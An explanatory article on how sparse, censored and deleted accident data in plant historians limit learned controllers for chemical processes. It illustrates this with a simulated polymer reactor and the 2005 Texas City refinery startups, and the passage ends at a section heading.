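# Effects of Incomplete Accident Data on Learned Controllers in Industrial Processes

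## What is a learned controller, and what data does it learn from?

A learned controller is an automatic controller that chooses its actions using a rule, or a model of the plant, that engineers have fitted to data. Chemical plants, refineries and power stations keep extensive operating records of their measurements, control actions, alarms and automatic shutdowns, and much of the work on learned control starts from these records. Nearly all of the data describes ordinary running and accidents are rare, so a controller fitted to it may have little data to guide it when an accident begins.

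In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) simulated a stirred tank of one cubic metre in which a liquid monomer turns into polymer, loosely based on vinyl acetate polymerising in benzene. Solvent, monomer and a small stream of initiator (a chemical that breaks apart into radicals to start the reaction) flow in continuously, and product flows out. Instruments at the outlet measure the monomer concentration, the polymer concentration and the temperature. The controller can adjust the initiator feed, up to 2.5 kg an hour, and the temperature of the coolant in the jacket around the tank, from 300 K to roughly 350 K. It gets no measurement of the amounts of initiator and radicals inside the tank, although both strongly affect what happens next.

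The reaction is exothermic (it gives off heat), and heat speeds it up, so it then gives off heat even faster. With the constants in this simulation, initiator breaks down almost six times as fast at 365 K as at 350 K, while the jacket removes heat only in proportion to the temperature difference between tank and coolant. Above a certain temperature, the cooling cannot keep up and the temperature climbs by itself, which is called thermal runaway. Durkin and colleagues put that threshold at about 365 K, depending on how much monomer and initiator the tank holds. The usual setpoint (the target value) is 350 K, and one product needs 355 K, which leaves a margin of ten to fifteen degrees.

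### The layers of plant control

Feedback loops make the fast adjustments. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller compares a measurement with its setpoint and moves a valve according to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Most controllers in the chemical industry are PID controllers, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). Reactor temperature is often controlled by two loops in cascade. The outer loop reads the tank temperature and sets a target for the coolant, and the inner loop moves the coolant valve to meet that target. PID loops work well near a steady state but less well on strongly nonlinear processes that never reach one.

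Many plants therefore run model predictive control (MPC) above the loops. According to Wu, Christofides and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial review of machine learning-based model predictive control methods*, industry has used MPC extensively since the 1980s. In the cycle they describe, the MPC uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of different sequences of actions over the next stretch of time, picks the best sequence that respects the limits, and carries out only the first action. It then takes fresh measurements and repeats the process. Typically the MPC passes setpoints down to the PID loops instead of moving the valves itself, as in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024). Large plants may add a slower layer on top, a real-time optimiser that recalculates the most profitable operating point every few hours or days (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues,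 2023, *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*).

Operators supervise all of this. They change setpoints, switch loops to manual and respond to alarms, which sound when a measurement leaves its normal range. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives one in ten as the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action when it is needed. A plant may assume a chance as low as one in a hundred, but only if it takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

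The safety system is separate from the ordinary controls. It includes trips, which automatically shut down equipment when a measurement crosses a safety limit, and interlocks, which block control actions that could start a hazard. On the polymer reactor, a trip might close the initiator valve and inject a chemical to stop the reaction when the tank reaches 360 K (an invented figure). HSE asks for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system, for instance through separate sensors, wiring and logic, because otherwise one fault could disable both. It also does not allow owners to claim that an ordinary control system fails less often than once in 100,000 hours, or a little over eleven years. That limit would presumably apply to a learned controller in the same role.

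Learned controllers usually act alongside the PID loops or just above them. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the work on fast loops keeps the PID controller and uses learning to tune or extend it, while other work uses learning to choose setpoints. An earlier survey, *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), includes a design in which a learned optimiser plans a trajectory and an MPC follows it. The simulated reactor also fits this pattern, since its learned controller adjusts the coolant temperature and initiator feed every half hour. The trips should stay in place around the learned controller. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025 by the American and Australian cyber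 security agencies (CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate), lists bypassing safety processes as one risk of using AI in plant control.

### States, actions and values

The vocabulary for learned controllers comes mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving scores.

The state, *s*, describes the plant at one moment. For the reactor it consists of nine numbers: the three measurements, the distances of polymer concentration and temperature from their setpoints, how fast those two distances are changing, and the current settings of initiator feed and coolant. Strictly, this is an observation, since the true state includes the unmeasured initiator and radicals. The action, *a*, is a change to both the initiator feed and the coolant temperature. A policy, π, is any rule that maps states to actions, so a hand-tuned PID loop is also a policy.

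The reward, *r*, is a score for each step. Durkin and colleagues reward the controller for shrinking the total error since the previous step and add a bonus of up to 10 points when both polymer and temperature are close to target. If the temperature runs more than 50 K past its setpoint, they count it as a thermal runaway and set the reward to −1000.

A single reward does not settle whether an action was wise, because the consequences may arrive hours later. The value function Q adds them up:

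$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\,\right]$$

Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following policy π from then on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A controller that has good estimates of Q can choose the action with the highest value in each state. Bloor and colleagues use costs instead of rewards, so in their notation the best action has the lowest value.

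In an invented example, the tank stands at 352 K with too little polymer during start-up, and the controller can either add initiator or leave the feed alone. Adding initiator reaches the target sooner, which is worth 5 more points, but it may cause a runaway ten steps (five hours) later. With γ at 0.9, the value Durkin and colleagues used in training, the penalty enters Q as −1000 × 0.9¹⁰, or about −349. If a runaway follows one time in a hundred, the average penalty is about 3.5 points and adding initiator is still better. If it follows two times in a hundred, the average penalty is about 7 points and leaving the feed alone is better. The better choice therefore depends on a small probability, which has to be estimated from some source.

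### Four ways to build one

Behaviour cloning trains a controller to copy recorded actions. Training uses pairs of states and actions, and adjusts the policy until it assigns high probability to whatever the operator or older controller did in each recorded state. The method does not use rewards, so it does not distinguish good recorded actions from bad ones. Durkin and colleagues expect it to work well when the examples are skilled and cover the plant's states well, and poorly otherwise, though they would always run it as a baseline.

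A second approach keeps the optimiser of an ordinary MPC and replaces the engineer's equations with a learned plant model. Wu and colleagues describe a neural network that takes the current state and action and predicts the state one sampling period later, so the training data are triples of state, action and next state. Nobody needs to score the data, because the engineer writes the objective and the limits into the optimiser by hand. The engineer can forbid 360 K even if the reactor has never reached it, but the safety benefit depends on the model's accuracy, because the optimiser checks the limit against predicted temperatures. Wu and colleagues warn that some learned models generalise poorly beyond their training data.

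Such a model can learn from the operating record or from experiments on the plant. Experiments on slow processes take a long time and often mean stopping production, as Himmel and colleagues point out, and bulk chemical plants run on tight margins. Using the record costs less, but it may no longer match the plant, because equipment fouls and ages and engineers redesign it. A hybrid model partly addresses this by keeping the known physics, such as mass and energy balances, and learning only the rest from data. Hybrids extrapolate better than models built purely from data.

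Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy that maximises reward from a fixed record, without trying any action on the plant. It needs the state, action, reward and next state for every step, though an engineer can compute the reward afterwards from the stored temperatures and concentrations. The learned policy can outperform every controller in the data. Durkin and colleagues hope for a policy that combines the best stretches of many different runs, aggressive where the reactor allows it and cautious elsewhere. The method is more vulnerable than cloning to gaps in the record, because it is designed to depart from past practice but can evaluate new actions only from records of that practice.

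Reinforcement learning in a simulator lets the program experiment freely, because simulated accidents harm nobody. It doesn't need the operating record, except where engineers used plant data to set the simulator's constants. Durkin and colleagues give several reasons for preferring historical data. Detailed dynamic simulators are expensive to build and maintain, so most processes have none; they run slowly; and a policy that works on the simulated plant performs worse on the real one. Their own experiments, however, used simulated data. Some methods combine the two approaches. Bloor and colleagues describe methods that train the controller inside a learned model of the plant, and if that model was learned from the operating record, it has the same gaps.

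### What the record covers

The behaviour policy is the mix of operators and older controllers whose actions produced the record. Usually nobody can write it down, because it combines automatic control with years of manual adjustments by different people. It determines the support of the data, which is the set of situation-action pairs that appear in the record. For example, a record may contain thousands of half-hours at 350 K, some at 358 K, and many large increases in initiator feed, but no large increase at 358 K.

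Even a large record can have very thin support. Bloor and colleagues note that most industrial controllers are deterministic, so they respond the same way each time a situation recurs, and the data contain no examples of the alternatives. Durkin and colleagues avoided this by simulating controllers with 100 random tunings, whose strengths varied over a tenfold range. The cautious ones failed to reach the setpoint within 100 hours, and the aggressive ones risked a runaway. A plant manager would probably not allow this on a real reactor.

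Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. Sometimes the plant changes, as when the cooling jacket fouls and removes less heat than it used to. The controller can also cause the shift. If it doses a little more initiator than the operators did, the reactor reaches hotter states than they ever allowed, which the record doesn't cover. Some offline methods respond with pessimism, which means assigning low value to actions that the data cover poorly. Safety engineers have long had the same underlying worry. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) says of a class of systems including chemical plants, refineries and power stations that the usual argument for their safety holds only while they operate in conditions like those their designers considered.

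### Time series, event logs and accident reports

A plant's "accident data" may mean any of three things, and a controller can learn directly from only one of them.

A plant stores its measurements in a database called the process historian. Each entry gives an instrument, a time and a value. An engineer can line the entries up at regular intervals, say every half hour, so that each row contains the state at one time, the adjustments made then, and the state at the next time. All the record-based methods use these rows, with a reward computed for each.

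Alarm and trip logs list events. HSE wants every alarm to show the condition, the part of the plant, the action required, the priority, the time and the status, and wants protection systems to indicate that they were called on and that they acted. An engineer can use these entries to label historian data, matching times to find the data that led up to a trip and marking it as an upset, a departure from normal operation that may or may not end in an accident. The log alone does not contain the trajectory. For example, an entry that records high temperature at 03:14 does not show how the temperature reached that point or what the initiator feed was along the way. Counting entries can also overstate the number of disturbances, because a single disturbance can set off a flood of alarms.

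Investigators write accident reports in prose after the event. These reports are often the fullest account of how an accident happened, and they may be the only record of a maintenance error or a misunderstanding between shifts. None of the four methods can learn from them directly. Suppose a report states that the temperature rose quickly after the operator reduced the cooling. A training row for the polymer reactor needs nine numbers from before the action, the exact changes in coolant and initiator, and nine numbers from half an hour later, and the sentence contains none of these. The accident may also have happened in a vessel of another size, with other chemicals and instruments, so even exact figures would describe a different plant.

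Even if the investigators had recovered every measurement from the right reactor, a five-hour accident recorded at half-hour intervals would give ten rows of data. The start-up data alone for the simulated reactor have 20,000 rows.

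## Why do a plant's records contain so few accidents?

Most plants have no data about a runaway, because engineers install several layers of protection that make accidents rare. Suppose that over five years the polymer reactor has 20 upsets that would end in a runaway if nobody did anything (the numbers here are invented, except for the operator's failure rate). At HSE's typical rate, the operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, so two of the 20 upsets reach the trip. If the trip fails one time in a hundred, the expected number of runaways is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 in five years, or one every 250 years. A five-year record then has about a 2% chance of containing a runaway.

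This assumes that the operator and the trip fail independently, which is optimistic because both may rely on the same thermometer. But even if runaways were ten times as frequent, more than four in five such records would contain none.

Dangerous upsets are rare, but an engineer would still have 20 to learn from if all of them reached the training set. Most or all of them can be lost before then.

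### Upsets that end early

Censoring is the loss of an outcome because a trip or an operator ended the event early. On the reactor, the trip shuts off the initiator when the temperature reaches 360 K (the invented figure from earlier), and runaway starts at about 365 K. After a trip, the record shows the temperature climbing and then falling. It doesn't show whether the temperature would have levelled off at 362 K or carried on to 400 K. If *M* is the peak that the reactor would have reached without the trip, the record establishes only that *M* ≥ 360 K.

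Operators also censor events, and less predictably. One may increase the cooling at 354 K while another waits until 357 K. Operators also interrupt upsets that would have settled anyway. Suppose the reactor has 60 upsets in the five years. Thirty settle without help, operators end 28, and the trip ends two. Of the 30 interrupted upsets, 20 would have become runaways, but they look much like the other ten. The record therefore shows only that the chance of an upset becoming a runaway if left alone is between 0 in 60 and 30 in 60. The true figure is 20 in 60, but counting the recorded runaways gives zero.

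The 30 upsets that settled are not a fair sample either. Operators tend to step in when an upset looks bad, so the ones they leave alone are presumably milder. An engineer who estimated the danger from these 30 alone would conclude that upsets on this reactor usually settle without intervention.

Censoring matters less if the same trip will always stay in place with the new controller, because the engineer can penalize every trip and train the controller to avoid them. But the right penalty depends on how often the trip fails and how bad the result is, and the record contains neither. If a new controller caused 20 trips in five years instead of two, the expected number of runaways would also rise tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.2.

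### Instruments and historians

The next losses happen in measurement. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), a guide to preparing plant data, describes pressure taps that plug up in cold weather and sensors calibrated for operating conditions the plant has since left. It also warns that a tag, a named channel in a historian, may look like a raw measurement when it is a calculated value that the control system has already smoothed or clipped.

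Clipping can hide a whole accident. Suppose the reactor's temperature transmitter covers 300 to 370 K (an invented range). In a runaway, the stored temperature climbs to 370 K and stays there. Durkin and colleagues count a runaway on the usual product only above 400 K. An engineer who applied that rule to this historian would find no runaways, and the penalty for them would never enter the training data. The engineer might also mistake the flat line at 370 K for a broken instrument, which is why Siang and colleagues recommend checking any tag that doesn't move.

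Historians then lose more through compression. To save storage, many of them keep only some of the readings and fill in the rest with straight lines. *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses* (Thornhill, Shoukat Choudhury and Shah, 2004) studies a common method called swinging door compression. The algorithm places one pivot a distance Δ above the last stored reading and another the same distance below it, where Δ is a threshold set by the engineer. It draws a line from the upper pivot that stays on or above every later reading, and a line from the lower pivot that stays on or below every one. These lines are the "doors", and they swing apart as readings arrive. When they open wider than parallel, the algorithm stores the reading before the latest one, discards everything between the two stored readings, and starts again from the newly stored one.

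In the invented example below, the reactor is making its 355 K product and the instrument takes a reading once a minute. Δ is 2 K, so the pivots are at 357 K and 353 K. Slopes are in kelvin per minute, and the doors have opened past parallel once the upper slope exceeds the lower slope.

| Minute | Temperature (K) | Upper door slope | Lower door slope | Wider than parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
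| 0 | 355 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 355 | −2 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 358 | 0.5 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 355 | 0.5 | 0.67 | No |
| 4 | 355 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No (exactly parallel) |
| 5 | 355 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes |

At minute 5 the algorithm stores the reading from minute 4. The historian now holds 355 K at minute 0 and 355 K at minute 4, with a straight line between them. The record shows a steady temperature, although the reactor came within 2 K of its trip. The algorithm can therefore lose a peak larger than its threshold, as it did with this 3 K peak. If the peak had reached 359 K at the same minute, the doors would have opened past parallel at minute 3 and the algorithm would have stored the peak.

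Compression is therefore unlikely to erase a full runaway, which lasts for many readings and covers tens of degrees. It is more likely to erase small, brief excursions, including some near misses and early signs of trouble.

To measure the damage, Thornhill and colleagues compressed three uncompressed flow signals from BP plants by a factor of ten. Each signal was nearly three hours long, with a reading every ten seconds. One oscillated about once every 20 readings, and its compressed version missed some of the oscillations because the average straight segment was longer than half a cycle. The compressed signals also varied less than the originals. Two of the three signals passed a test for linear behaviour before compression but failed it once the compression factor exceeded three, so an engineer might have diagnosed a nonlinearity that compression had created. In a separate dataset from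 Celanese Canada, the historian had kept only about one reading in 94 for the most compressed tag.

All three BP signals came from steady operation, so this experiment doesn't show how many upsets compression loses. In *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025) at Saudi Aramco tested the swinging door method on synthetic sensor signals. They reported that with overly aggressive compression, the analysis missed 35% of brief anomalies. One of their aggressive settings kept 80 readings out of 1,000. The 35% suggests that the problem is real, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the rate on a plant, because the signals were synthetic and the paper describes the anomaly test only briefly.

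Storage has become cheaper, and according to Siang and colleagues many plants have turned compression off. Compression may still affect the older data in their historians, so an engineer who goes further back to find more upsets may be searching the data least likely to show them clearly.

Resampling has a similar effect even without compression. If the training rows are half an hour apart, as on the simulated reactor, a peak that lasts one minute has about a one in thirty chance of appearing in any row.

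### Deletion before training

Engineers also remove abnormal periods on purpose. The clearest documented case is Imubit, a company that sells learned controllers to refineries and other plants. Imubit states on an undated product page, *Discover Your Plant's True Process Relationship*, that it removes periods with upsets, shutdowns or startups from the training data. It also excludes flows, temperatures and pressures outside the normal operating range if it judges them unrepresentative of the process. Imubit typically trains its models on two to five years of history. This practice would delete all 60 upsets in the example, including the two that reached the trip.

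Engineers have good reasons to delete these data. During a startup, operators may run loops by hand, some equipment is still cold or empty, and some instruments read outside their useful range. The relation between coolant and reactor temperature then differs from the one during the rest of the year. A model fitted to both periods may perform worse in normal operation, where the plant spends most of its time and earns its money. Some of the deleted readings are also wrong. Siang and colleagues, who include engineers at a refinery and at controls companies, likewise advise discarding data outside the normal operating range, so Imubit's practice is probably not unusual.

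Imubit also describes safeguards that don't depend on the model having been trained on data from upsets. It says that the controller writes setpoints only between upper and lower bounds, and that limits on the controlled variables take priority over optimisation. A plant can also switch such a controller off when something goes wrong.

The deleted periods contain most of the plant's own evidence of how upsets develop. Siang and colleagues themselves caution that a model of the plant's dynamics needs data from transitions as well as from steady running. Switching the controller off helps only once somebody has noticed the upset. Until then, the plant still looks roughly normal, and the controller may keep choosing actions for a situation that its engineers removed from the training data. Startups are also dangerous, and the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery happened during one.

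Deletion can also happen by accident. Siang and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants to remove shutdowns from a feed-rate tag and filters out every value below a threshold. The filter also removes low readings from outside the shutdowns, some of which may come from upsets. Another common rule discards any reading *x* more than three standard deviations from the mean:

$$|x-\mu|>3\sigma$$

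If the reactor's temperature has a mean of 350 K and a standard deviation of 2 K (invented figures), this rule deletes every reading above 356 K, whether the thermometer is faulty or the reactor is actually that hot. The deleted readings include those from the last four degrees before the trip and all those from any runaway beyond it.

Imubit acknowledges the shortage of abnormal data in a more recent article, *Industrial machine learning in process plant operations*. Its suggested remedies include anomaly detection and models that estimate quantities the plant seldom measures. These may help operators spot trouble earlier, but they don't supply examples of how to respond.

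### Near misses and public accident collections

An engineer who finds no accidents in the historian might look for reports instead. Near misses would be the most useful, because there should be many more of them than accidents. But a near miss usually enters a reporting system only if somebody recognises it and writes it down, and people may not do so because, for example, they fear blame or feel that nothing really happened.

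Workers may also have come to regard a dangerous practice as normal. In August 2025, workers at U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works in Pennsylvania were flushing a gas valve with pressurised water when the valve ruptured. The explosion killed two people and injured 11. According to *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast that killed 2* (Raby, 2026), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that employees had cleaned valves this way for at least three years and that the company had no written procedure for it. Each earlier flush that ended safely was arguably a near miss, but workers could not have reported it as a departure from procedure because no procedure existed.

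Public accident collections mostly cover events in which someone was hurt or something was destroyed. Under a rule in force since March 2020, plant owners must tell the CSB about any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. They need not report a runaway that the trip stops at 360 K or a leak that disperses harmlessly.

Owners reported over 500 serious incidents in 43 states in the rule's first five years, or around 100 a year nationwide, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Volume 3 of Chemical Incident Reports*. For most of them, the public learns little more than the company's name, the place, the date and the type of harm. By February 2026 the CSB had published summaries of 94 incidents, each with a probable cause, according to its *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Volume 4 of Incident Reports* (2026). The summaries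 are based on information from the companies. Full investigations are rarer. The CSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists six new deployments and four final reports for the year, from a staff of 42.

Europe has two well-known collections. The European Commission runs eMARS, to which EU member states must report major accidents at sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. The reporting criteria include deaths, injuries, damage and the quantity released. Countries may also add near misses they consider technically interesting. The public version leaves out site names. France's ARIA database, which an office of the environment ministry maintains, is broader and includes events that could have caused harm but didn't, so it contains many smaller incidents. Both databases describe events in prose and categories rather than time series.

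The figure of 500 is a minimum. Owners failed to report some of the events in the CSB's database on time, and other events may never have been reported. Estimating how many are missing would take an independent count, for example from hospital or insurance records. Dividing 500 by the number of American plants therefore wouldn't give a reliable accident rate.

The American collection may also stop growing. President Trump's fiscal 2026 budget proposed eliminating the CSB's funding (AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year*, 2025), but Congress gave the agency $14 million (Sherwood's *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, 2026). The administration told Sherwood that the CSB duplicates other agencies' work, while CSB staff say no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters. For fiscal 2027, the president again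 proposed $0 (the CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*), and a House bill would provide $8 million (the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*). A stopgap law funds federal agencies until 11 December 2026 unless Congress passes full-year funding first (National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). The CSB was still publishing in November 2026, when it released a safety video on equipment for remotely shutting off hazardous flows.

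### Four kinds of gap

Censoring leaves outcomes out of the records, while rarity, compression and deletion mostly leave out states. Even a complete, uncompressed record of every upset can lack two other things.

Plant records also show little variety in actions, because operators and controllers rarely vary their responses. Siang and colleagues describe an example from distillation, where sending more liquid back down the column (the reflux) makes the top product purer. Operators and controllers raise the reflux whenever purity drops, so high reflux appears in the record alongside low purity, and a naive model will learn that reflux makes the product worse. To learn the true effect, the model would need records of periods when purity fell and nobody changed the reflux, or when somebody changed the reflux for an unrelated reason.

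Other actions are missing from the historian because people carry them out by hand. Two probable examples are the flushing at Clairton and an error at the Martinez refinery in California in February 2025, when contract workers opened a flange on a pipe that was still in use. The CSB cites the refinery's estimate of $924 million in damage. The historian may have shown nothing unusual in the minutes before the Martinez accident.

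The other possible gap is a variable that the historian doesn't store. In May 2026 a tank of caustic liquid ruptured at a pulp mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. According to WFTV's *Officials*, a news report from November 2026, the state's investigation found that ultrasonic tests going back to 2025 had shown the tank to be unsafe. The mill's owner disputes the state's description of its conduct as "egregious and willful". Inspectors use such tests to measure the remaining thickness of a tank's wall, and usually record the results in inspection reports. A controller that received only levels, flows and temperatures would have had no direct sign of the thinning wall, however many years of data its engineers had used.

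| Gap | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing outcomes | A trip or an operator ends the event early, or an instrument reaches the end of its range | The reactor trips at 360 K, so nobody learns whether it would have run away (invented) |
| Missing states | Accidents are rare, historians drop short peaks, and engineers delete abnormal periods | Imubit removes upsets, shutdowns and startups from its training data |
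| Missing actions | Operators respond the same way each time, or people do the work by hand and the historian has no entry for it | Operators always raise the reflux when purity falls; workers at Clairton flush valves by hand |
| Missing variables | The plant has no instrument for the quantity, or keeps the results somewhere else | The condition of the tank wall at Longview, which inspectors tested with ultrasound |

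## What does a record without accidents prove?

A plant with no accidents on record may be safe, or it may not have run often enough for an accident to happen. A distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. Between April 2000 and early March 2005, operators started the tower 18 times without an explosion. On the next startup, on 23 March 2005, the tower overflowed, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. No learned controller was involved, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined the computer data from all these startups, so it is possible to work out what a controller trained on that data would probably have learned.

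### Nineteen startups

The tower, called the raffinate splitter, was 170 feet (52 m) tall. It separated a petroleum liquid into a light part, which left from the top as vapour, and a heavy part, which collected at the bottom. Pumps sent some of the heavy liquid through a furnace and back into the tower to supply heat. The rest went to storage through a valve that, in automatic mode, adjusted to keep the liquid level at the bottom of the tower steady.

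According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report on the accident, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the written procedure called for operators to fill the tower until the level transmitter read 50 percent, or about 6.5 feet of liquid, and to put the valve in automatic. In practice, they usually filled it higher and worked the valve by hand. On the night before the explosion, an operator filled the tower to a reading of 99 percent. The day operator found it at 97 percent, thought this was normal, and could not recall a startup with a level as low as 50 percent.

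The operators did this because the level swung widely during startups, and if it fell too far, the furnace would lose its flow of liquid and trip, which stopped the startup. Losing the flow could also damage the furnace tubes. BP had not trained the operators on the dangers of overfilling a tower, so they had little reason to fear a high level.

| Event | Count over the 19 startups |
|---|---|
| Level rose above the transmitter's range | 15 startups, 8 of them for over an hour |
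| High-level alarm (72 percent) | 65 times, over 50 hours in total |
| Low-level alarm (35 percent) | 9 times, just over 5 hours in total |
| Pressure passed its alarm limit of 32 psi | 14 startups |
| Level stayed in range and pressure stayed within its limits | 1 startup |

These counts include the day of the accident, when both the level and the pressure went too high. So the level rose above the transmitter's range in 14 of the 18 earlier startups, and the pressure passed its limit in 13. Twice after the start of 2003, the pressure rose far enough that it probably opened the relief valves, which protect the tower by letting material out. BP investigated none of these startups.

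The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* gives an earlier, lower count of 16 previous startups, 13 with excess liquid and eight with at least double the normal pressure. The Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (2005) dates those findings to 27 October 2005, well over a year before the final report. The investigators may have found two more startups after that, or changed what they counted as a startup. Most of the startups were abnormal in both counts.

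### A reading of 78 percent

The transmitter measured the liquid level only within a five-foot span in the bottom nine feet of the tower. On 23 March the operators pumped liquid in for about three hours with the valve to storage closed, and the level rose far above that span. The CSB worked out the true levels afterwards.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
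|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Ten minutes after the last of these readings, liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe and forced the relief valves open. The liquid ran into a drum whose stack was open to the air, shot up out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at 1:20 p.m.

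The reading fell while the tower filled because the transmitter worked by buoyancy and the liquid had become less dense. Liquid lifts a solid body called a displacer, and the instrument converts the lift into a level. Once liquid covers the whole displacer, the lift depends only on the liquid's density. The CSB's tests implied that a fully covered displacer would read 100 percent in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. By the time the tower overflowed, the liquid at its base had reached 300°F (149°C) and its density had dropped to about 0.55 times that of water. Dividing 0.55 by 0.705 gives 0.78, or 78 percent, which matches the reading on the operators' screen.

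Above nine feet, then, the level signal measured temperature. The operators were used to seeing the level drop as the tower warmed up, so the falling numbers looked like a startup going well. A second alarm, which should have sounded at about eight feet, had failed. The sight glass (a window for checking the level by eye) had for years been too dirty to read.

This is worse than the earlier example of the reactor thermometer stuck at the top of its range, because a flat line at the maximum at least suggests that something is wrong. A reading that drifts down from 97 to 78 percent looks like an ordinary measurement, and a data historian would store it as one.

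### What a controller would have learned

A controller trained by behaviour cloning would run the tower high, because operators did so in nearly all the startups and left few examples of the level in the written procedure. The high-level alarm would have little influence on the controller, because operators had carried on while it sounded for more than 50 hours.

Copying the habit might not have reproduced the accident, though. The day operator kept the valve shut partly because he believed he had been told not to send heavy liquid to storage. That instruction came by phone and radio, and nobody wrote it in the logbook. A cloned controller would not have received it and might have opened the valve as early as operators had in other startups. It would still have run the tower at levels nobody could measure, where such a mistake is much harder to catch.

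In offline reinforcement learning, what the controller learns depends on the rewards. Suppose an engineer assigns a penalty to each furnace trip, and some of the nine low-level episodes ended in a trip. The controller would learn that low levels lead to penalties. The record before 23 March contains no penalty for overfilling, so a high level would look strictly better.

The engineer could add a penalty for unsafe levels, but BP's own documents would not have helped to set it. They gave no upper limit for the level in this tower, so BP's system for tracking departures from its limits never recorded a high level as a departure. Their pressure limit of 70 psi was out of date, because BP had lowered the tower's maximum pressure to 40 psi in 2003. On the day of the accident the pressure peaked at about 63 psi. A reward based on the documented limits would therefore not have penalised even the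 startup that killed 15 people.

Adding the accident to the training data, with a huge penalty at the end, might not fix this. The penalty would follow a level reading that had fallen well below its initial 97 percent over three hours, so an algorithm trained on those numbers could attribute the penalty to the level being too low.

A learned plant model would have a similar problem. For startups in which the liquid rose above the transmitter's range, the model would be fitted to readings that fell as the liquid warmed, regardless of the true level. An optimiser using this model could keep the predicted reading below any limit the engineer chose while the tower filled.

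The flow measurements were more useful. At 10:10 a.m. liquid was entering at 20,000 barrels a day, and a faulty reading showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving, though probably none was. Even by that figure, the tower was gaining about 28,000 gallons an hour. It held about 155,000 gallons when full, so the level should have been rising by roughly 30 feet an hour. A hybrid model that kept the mass balance could have predicted this rise. Its engineers would have noticed that the flows and the level readings disagreed, and then had to work out which to believe.

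### How much 18 safe startups can show

Even with perfect instruments, 18 startups are few. Suppose that each startup has the same probability *p* of ending in an explosion and that the startups are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others. The probability of *n* safe startups in a row is then

$$(1-p)^n$$

If *p* were 10 percent, the chance of 18 safe startups would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15 percent, so a tower that exploded on one startup in ten could plausibly have had this record. If *p* were 20 percent, the chance would be under 2 percent, so a risk that high is hard to reconcile with the record.

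A common place to draw the line is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the 95 percent upper bound. It is 15.3 percent for *n* = 18 and 14.6 percent for *n* = 19, so counting the final startup as a trial makes little difference. The true risk may have been far lower than 15 percent, but the count of safe startups is not enough to establish that.

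There is a shortcut for larger *n*. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a hundred startups without an accident give an upper bound of about 3 percent on the risk per startup, and a thousand give about 0.3 percent. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 startups without an accident. The Texas City tower averaged just under four startups a year, so reaching that number would have taken roughly 8,000 years.

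The same reasoning applies to running time, with hours in place of startups. HSE's limit for ordinary control systems is one failure in 100,000 hours. To support even that limit from a clean record alone, a plant would need to run for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a failure.

These bounds matter because a learned controller may reduce frequent small losses while increasing the risk of a rare, enormous one. In an invented example, filling the tower to 50 percent leads to a furnace trip in 10 percent of startups, filling it to 97 percent leads to one in 1 percent, and an explosion is as bad as 10,000 trips. The high level then prevents 0.09 trips per startup on average, but it is worse overall if it raises the chance of an explosion by more than 0.09 ÷ 10,000, or nine in a million. Ruling out a risk that small would take over 300,000 safe startups at the high level. Eighteen startups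 are too few to show which level is better, although each would seem to favour the high one.

Counting the accident gives one explosion in 19 startups, or about 5 percent. That isn't a fair estimate for towers like this one either, because the CSB examined these startups in a 300-page report only after the tower exploded, and it did not do the same for similar towers that never exploded.

### Near misses in the record

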